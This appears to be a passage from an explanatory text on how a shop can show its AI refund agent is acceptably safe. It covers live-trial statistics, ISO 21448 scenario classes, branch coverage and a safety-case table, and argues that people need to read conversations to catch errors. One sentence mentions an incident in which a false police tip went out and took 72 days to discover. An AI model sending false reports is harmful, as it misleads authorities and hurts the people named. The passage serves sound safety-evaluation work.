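Observing real use has a statistical advantage because every live request comes from the operational profile. A shop that pays 200 refunds a day reaches 2,995 trials in 15 days and 29,956 in about five months. But if the provider replaces the model every two months, the shop never gets beyond about 12,000 trials of the same agent, which support a failure rate of about 1 in 4,000.

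These refunds count as clean trials only if somebody checks them, because a wrong payment that nobody notices looks like a success. The false police tip went out on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later. The police department called the delay unacceptable. A shop would find some kinds of error sooner if it compared payments with approvals every day, but a refund to the wrong Ana matches its approval. A person has to read a random sample of the conversations to catch that error.

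### Known and unknown scenarios in road vehicles

Car makers face the same difficulty with automatic braking and self-driving. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for instance when low sun blinds a camera or a sensor mistakes a bridge for an obstacle. It classifies scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Applied to the shop, the scheme looks like this:

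| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A refund of 40 to a customer on file | A refund of 600 without review |
| **Unknown** | An unfamiliar dialect that the agent understands | A score of NaN, before anybody thought of it |

For known hazards, the developers change the design or restrict where the system may operate, then test that this works. They search for unknown hazards through long drives on public roads, randomised simulation and analysis of how conditions might combine. Each hazard they find gets its own tests. The standard does not require them to find every hazard. They set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk in advance, argue from the evidence that they have met it, and keep monitoring the cars after they go on sale.

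Branch coverage belongs almost entirely in the top row, because testers write tests for scenarios they know. An unvisited branch can occasionally point to a scenario the programmer anticipated but the tester did not.

The scheme transfers only partly to agents. A car maker can restrict automatic driving to motorways in daylight, but a shop can hardly restrict what customers write. The shop can still restrict what the agent does in reply. The kernel receives four fields however strange the conversation was, and four fields allow far fewer unknown scenarios than free text does.

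### Where coverage fits in a safety case

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often have to set out all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They start with a main claim, split it into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the underlying point that a safety claim about an AI model is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

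Suppose the shop's main claim is that fewer than 1 refund in 1,000 goes out against its policy. A short safety case might contain these parts:

| Claim | Evidence | Collect it again when |
|---|---|---|
| Tests have run every outcome in `decide` | 100% branch coverage | the code changes |
| `decide` follows the written policy | Tests written from the policy, mutation score, proof | the code or the policy changes |
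| Every payment passes through `decide` | Trials with a kernel that always denies, comparison with the provider's statement | the shop adds a tool or an account |
| `decide` receives true facts | Attempts to supply each input from the wrong source | a data source changes |
| The policy covers the dangers that matter | Tests of the whole agent, fuzzing, past incidents | the model, the business or the attacks change |
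| Fewer than 1 refund in 1,000 goes wrong in use | 2,995 random live refunds, checked by a person, with no failures | the model, the prompt or the mix of customers changes |

Coverage is direct evidence for only the first claim. That claim supports the second, because a reviewer who relies on the policy tests needs to know that they did not skip any code. If coverage drops to 87.5%, the shop has to explain the gap before it can rely on those tests. Even 100% coverage does not support the last four claims.

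The kernel does better in the right-hand column. When the provider replaces the model, the shop has to repeat the expensive work in the last two rows, but the coverage report and the proof remain valid because `decide` has not changed.

A safety case can also become a way of defending a decision already made. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. One protection is to write beside each claim what would refute it. A single outcome that no test has reached would refute the first claim in the table. A harmful refund that broke no rule would refute the fifth, but the shop will see one only if somebody is reading the conversations.
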